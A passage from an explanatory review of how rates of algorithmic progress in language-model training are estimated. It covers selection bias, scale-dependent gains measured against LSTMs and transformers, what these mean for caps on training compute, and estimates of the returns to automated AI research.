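Whitfill measured the size of the effect by simulating results for the real dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected. In the simulation, the true growth rate of data efficiency was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when laboratories with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). Whitfill warns that these estimates depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ from one another.

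It's hard to say which direction is more realistic. A company with strong engineers may be good at both gathering data and designing models. But a company that is ahead because of its methods may not need the largest training run.

One comparison suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments with fixed methods put the exponent for data at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection bias explains the entire gap, they underestimated the exponent by a factor of about nine and overestimated the growth rate they attributed to better methods by the same factor. Applying this correction to the whole rate would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to over six years and reduce the yearly gain from about 2.7× to 1.12×. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

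One such reason is that the preferred law in the 2024 paper has no term for irreducible loss. As in the xLSTM fits, omitting that floor makes exponents look smaller. If the data term made up a tenth of the total loss, a true exponent of 0.37 would appear as about 0.04. The coefficient for time would shrink in the same proportion, so the rate, which is the ratio of the two, would hardly change. This agrees with Ho and colleagues' finding that including a floor makes little difference to their halving time. The data term is probably a larger share of the loss in small, older models, so the missing floor may explain only part of the gap. Still, the low exponent alone is weak evidence that the rate is nine times too high.

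Whitfill suggests two remedies. Researchers can run experiments in which they assign the compute or the methods, or they can look for something that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting the quality of their methods. A delayed delivery of chips might qualify, if the laboratory didn't use the wait to improve its methods.

### What the time term contains

The time term covers everything that made newer models better at a given number of parameters and tokens, including better training text. Even a perfectly estimated rate would therefore not isolate progress in architecture. Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement comes from better text.

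He begins by noting that designs have changed little. Qwen3, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 from 2023, yet performs far better. He attributes this mainly to Qwen3 training on more data and on text much closer to benchmark tasks. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully processed and often synthetic text, targeted at the abilities they want. They also pay heavily for this data. Epoch AI, in relaying his argument, notes that Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

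Ho finds this plausible because the architecture seems to have changed too little to account for the measured rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a gain of 10× a year would make it about a million times as efficient. It uses a mixture of experts and different forms of attention and position encoding, but Ho doubts that these changes could add up to a factor of a million.

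Training on a larger model's output is one way that data can produce very large gains. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. As with Orca, the implied gain of more than 30× leaves out the compute spent on the larger model.

Millidge's argument relies on experience in the field, not on measurements. Some estimates meant to exclude models trained on other models' output still show very fast progress, and Ho is not convinced that better data fully explains the numbers. But Patel and Han's experiments, which combined old and new model recipes with old and new datasets, support the direction of Millidge's claim, though only for small models.

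Data probably also matters more for some estimates than for others. A large set of synthetic maths problems can raise a model's score on a maths benchmark, but it should improve the model's perplexity on Wikipedia only slightly. Millidge's explanation therefore fits the recent benchmark-based rates better than the rate of about 3× a year that Ho and colleagues found for predicting text.

The formula with separate rates for parameters and data doesn't settle the matter, because the rate b measures how much each training token is worth, and a token can become more valuable because the text is better or because the model learns more from the same text. Ho and colleagues say their method can't distinguish the two. The split between parameters and data is also unstable. Most fits attributed the larger share to data, but according to Epoch AI, small changes in the fitting procedure sometimes reversed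 this.

The same difficulty prevents such a regression from isolating most single innovations. Suppose every developer adopts rotary position encoding and filtered training text in the same year, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of 6. Rotary encoding might have contributed a factor of 1.5 and the filtered text a factor of 4, or the other way round. Both splits fit the published models equally well, because every model has either both changes or neither. More models of these two kinds would make the estimate of the combined factor more precise, but separating the two contributions requires training models with only one of the changes.

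## Reading a rate: the reference design and the level of compute

A measured rate of algorithmic progress can stay above zero even in years when nobody invents anything. If a new design's advantage over an old one grows with compute, a developer who adopts the new design once and then only trains larger models will measure a bigger gain over the old one every year.

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and transformers show how this works. Suppose a laboratory switches from the LSTM to the modern transformer in 2018 and trains a model with 10²⁰ FLOP. It then raises its compute by a factor of 4.2 a year, roughly the growth rate of frontier models, and never changes the design again:

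| Year | Transformer's training compute | Compute an LSTM would need | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 5.4 × 10²² | 540× |
| 2019 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 4.0 × 10²³ | 950× |
| 2020 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 1,660× |
| 2021 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,890× |

The gain rises by 75% a year, entirely because the laboratory buys more computation. If the laboratory stopped scaling in 2021, the gain would stay at 2,890×.

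Steven Byrnes gives a simpler version in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times at 2025 scale, an analyst can report a tenfold improvement over those seven years, even if the algorithms didn't change at all. (Byrnes calls this 50% a year, but tenfold over seven years is 39%.)

A regression on published models can contain the same error in a less visible form. The preferred law in the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues uses the same slope for every design. If transformers have a steeper slope, large transformers will perform better than the law predicts. Large transformers are also recent, so the difference appears in the fit as an effect of time. Byrnes concludes that the study's halving time of about eight months is mostly an artefact of the method. He may be right, but his argument depends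 on the LSTM's line staying straight far beyond any size anyone has trained.

### One series of models, several rates

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large modern transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. It does not grow when measured against dense transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts gives a constant gain of 2×.

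Their published exponents roughly imply the 63%. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the rounded exponents give 60% for the 2017-style transformer and 75% for the modern one. The 0% is less certain. Tian and colleagues found that the gain from mixture of experts grows by about 26% for every tenfold increase in compute. If so, the same series would improve on dense transformers by about 15% a year, again with no new invention. A commenter on the LessWrong post *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, which discusses the paper, also thinks a gain of 2× is too low. They read another set of experiments as showing a gain of 3× at a sparsity of 1 in 8 and 6× at 1 in 32, provided the sparser models train on more tokens per active parameter.

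The choice of reference can even make progress look negative. Take as the reference a transformer whose developer splits the budget between parameters and data as Kaplan and colleagues advised. Correcting that split gains almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP and more on either side. If the reference model's compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the apparent rate of progress is:

| Compute range | Apparent yearly change in the gain |
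|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP | −12% |
| 10¹⁹ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | +30% |
| 1.3 × 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | +69% |

All of these rates describe one correction that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022.

A rate measured against LSTMs is valid, and a forecaster can use it safely by keeping the rest of the calculation in the same units. In the laboratory example, effective compute measured in LSTM operations grows by a factor of 4.2 × 1.75, or about 7.3, a year. With the LSTM's exponent of 0.067, reducible loss falls by about 12.5% a year. In transformer operations, effective compute grows only 4.2-fold a year, but the exponent is 0.093, so the predicted fall in loss is again 12.5%. A forecaster who combines the 7.3-fold growth with the transformer's exponent wrongly predicts a fall of 17% a year, because this counts the transformer's steeper slope twice.

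### Fixed compute and growing compute

Someone with a fixed budget gains less from scale-dependent inventions than a company whose budget grows. Forethought compared the two cases in an August 2026 note, using figures from the November 2025 version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. In that version, the total gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400× for models at the frontier of compute. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, Forethought gets 155×.

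| Case | Gain, 2017 to 2025 | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier compute, growing each year | 21,400× | 3.5× | about 7 months |
| Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155× | 1.9× | about 13 months |
| Fixed, leaving out the switch from the LSTM | about 2.6× | 1.13× | nearly 6 years |

The last row is a rough calculation from the changes that Gundlach and colleagues treat as scale-invariant. It supports Forethought's remark that the 13-month figure still comes almost entirely from one design switch. By this accounting, a developer who already used transformers in 2017 and never increased compute would have gained very little from the later changes.

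The 155× figure also depends on which design uses the 10¹⁸ FLOP. In the November version, Gundlach and colleagues gave a figure of only 20× at that scale and pointed out that ten years of Moore's law would bring a larger gain, 32×. By the current rounded fits, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 26× if the LSTM uses 10¹⁸ FLOP and 91× if the transformer does. Mixture of experts would double both gains. The two published figures may therefore differ because one fixes the older design's compute and the other fixes the modern design's. Fixing the modern design's compute is the relevant choice for a small developer with a fixed budget, and by that measure algorithms improved faster than hardware, mostly through the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

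### How fast a cap on training compute erodes

Some proposals for slowing AI development would limit the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that, according to Forethought, would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but they chose a compute limit low enough to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress at that rate would soon use up any buffer, so they also propose restricting research on algorithms, a measure they describe as controversial.

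Forethought replies that the threefold rate comes from a period when compute was growing. Under a cap, developers can't collect the extra gains that existing designs give at larger scales. The cap would then last longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. The assumed rate makes a large difference:

| Yearly gain at fixed compute | Basis | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run is worth after five years |
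|---|---|---|
| 3× | the treaty's assumption | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1.9× | Forethought's 13-month doubling | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1.57× | Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, with data | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1.13× | scale-invariant changes only | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The third row is probably the best guide to ordinary pretraining progress, because Patel and Han kept compute fixed, used transformers throughout and included better data. But they measured that progress using hundreds of thousands of times less compute than the cap. None of the lower rates includes reasoning training or allows for another invention as large as the transformer.

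Reasoning training is a particular problem for a cap because it takes little compute compared with training the base model. The draft treaty would prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that already existed when it took effect. The drafters acknowledge that people can't be stopped from using models whose weights are already public, so this rule only limits how far people can modify them. The treaty would also require monitoring of medium-sized training runs and evaluation of the resulting models. If the evaluations worked, the treaty's enforcement body could observe how fast the cap was losing its effect instead of relying on a historical rate.

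A cap might also slow the discovery of new methods, but the evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent invention can look unremarkable in small experiments, so researchers with little compute may overlook it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett examined the compute used to develop past innovations and calculated what share researchers could still have developed under various caps. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

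Barnett gives each innovation equal weight, though, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the total gain to two changes. A cap that blocked only those two would barely alter his percentage. But both could have been discovered with well under 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cap at that level would not have prevented either.

The opposite policy is to let compute grow and restrict research. Forethought discusses a proposal called AI 2040, under which the largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. Forethought expects such restrictions to fail, because larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. Suppose an undiscovered design only matches today's transformers at 10²⁶ FLOP, but the ratio of its exponent to theirs is the same as the ratio of the transformer's to the LSTM's. At 10³² FLOP, its gain would be about 50× if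 the transformer uses that much compute and about 200× if the new design does. With a gain that large, researchers could see that the design was better even if they implemented it badly.

### Software-driven acceleration

The same distinction matters to the debate over a software intelligence explosion. The idea is that AI systems take over AI research, find better methods, and thereby produce more or better AI researchers, with no additional chips. Whether this loop accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, r. If efficiency A grows with cumulative research effort R as

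A = R^r

and AI systems on fixed hardware supply effort in proportion to A, then R grows at a proportional rate of R^(r−1). That rate rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation at such values, if there were no other bottleneck.

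Estimates of r compare past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. Scaling up existing designs also raised measured efficiency, so an analyst who credits all the efficiency growth to research will overestimate r. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, makes this objection to essentially all existing models of the explosion. The correction could be decisive. Changing the doubling time from 7 months to 13 roughly halves r, which would turn the range of 1.2 to 1.9 into about 0.6 to 1.0. This is only an illustration, because the correction comes from language models and the estimates cover other subfields too.

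Ho also describes an error in the other direction. Some estimates of r assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, while he guesses tenfold. In this simple model, replacing 3 with 10 roughly doubles r, so the two corrections nearly cancel. Ho calls the net effect unclear but has become more sceptical of an explosion. He still gives about a 15% chance of software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a year.

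Researchers who think compute won't be a decisive limit have several replies:

- Automated researchers might find a design that scales much better and apply it to the hardware they already have, or find many small gains that work at any scale. Ho accepts that this is possible but asks why human researchers haven't already found such methods.
- Past research may have favoured methods that work best at large scale because companies expected their compute to grow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that fixed compute could redirect research towards other methods.
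- Past rates may say little about future inventions. Forethought suggests that each level of compute opens a new pool of possible improvements. An explosion that began with enough hardware for runs of 10³² FLOP might find methods that are useless at 10²⁷.

Readers of the LessWrong post drew different conclusions from the same result. One argued that without more hardware, software improvements would be a "damp squib". Another replied that if two changes produced 91% of the progress, nobody can know what a third would do. The second argument is mainly a reason to be more uncertain about the future, which can raise the probability of an extreme outcome but gives no reason to expect one.

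Forethought's idea of new pools also has to be weighed against the depletion of old ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that researchers can find each idea only once, and lists the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues among the easy gains already used up. For fixed hardware, the outcome depends on how many unused ideas remain at that scale, which the historical rate doesn't measure.

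The amount of compute held fixed also matters. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that if better methods make capability rise more steeply with compute, the improvement at fixed compute could be much larger when that compute is large than when it is small. A large company could therefore see rapid progress without new chips even if a small laboratory saw little.

Scale dependence could also limit how many experiments researchers can run. A cluster that can perform 10²⁶ operations in a few months can run ten thousand experiments of 10²² FLOP or a single one of 10²⁶. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They don't know whether experiments have to grow that much, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to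 do it better.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the whole loop. They estimate that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined scale of benchmark results, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived. This is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration now, but it doesn't rule one out soon, because they think the figure has been rising.

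### Gains outside the critique

The critique based on scale dependence covers only part of algorithmic progress, which is the most serious objection to it. Gundlach and colleagues' main period ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and they ran no experiments on datasets, relying instead on published comparisons. One project claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset, but most common web datasets in its study were within a factor of three of one another.

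Ho adds that capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Scaling up an old invention can't explain that, because its gain grows only when compute does. He thinks better data is a more likely cause. The earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper accounts for a gain of 2.23× a year, while Ho guesses 10× for all training. That large gap leaves room for a contribution from better data, although Ho warns that the two figures measure somewhat different things.

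These other gains may depend on scale too. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers if the model sometimes produces them, so reasoning training may do little for a weak model. Ho thinks it would probably have been wasted on GPT-2. Forethought expects the benefit to grow with scale but knows of no study that measures how it changes with compute. Until someone measures this, the fixed-compute rates for pretraining are a poor guide to how fast reasoning models would improve on fixed hardware.

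### What a stated rate has to include

"Algorithms improve threefold a year" is too vague to use in either argument. A usable rate has five parts:

1. The reference design, including its training recipe. The same models can improve by 63% a year against an LSTM and not at all against a dense transformer.

2. The level of compute, whether it stays fixed or grows, and which of the two designs it belongs to. A rate for growing compute should come with the growth rate, so that a reader can work out what would happen if growth stopped.

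3. The metric. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate algorithmic efficiency with the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss, which they say fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Training time also falls when chips get faster. By Byrnes's rough split of the GPT-2 retraining, the number of operations fell only about 40-fold.

4. The period. Gundlach and colleagues' current total of 3,360× by 2023 is 2.1× a year if the count starts in 2012, when developers could already have built their LSTM. It is 3.9× a year if the count starts in 2017, when the transformer appeared.

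5. What counts as an algorithm. The rate should say whether it includes data, post-training, answers from a larger model, and extra computation when the model is used. For a cap on training compute, all of these matter, because developers can use them to improve a model without exceeding the cap.
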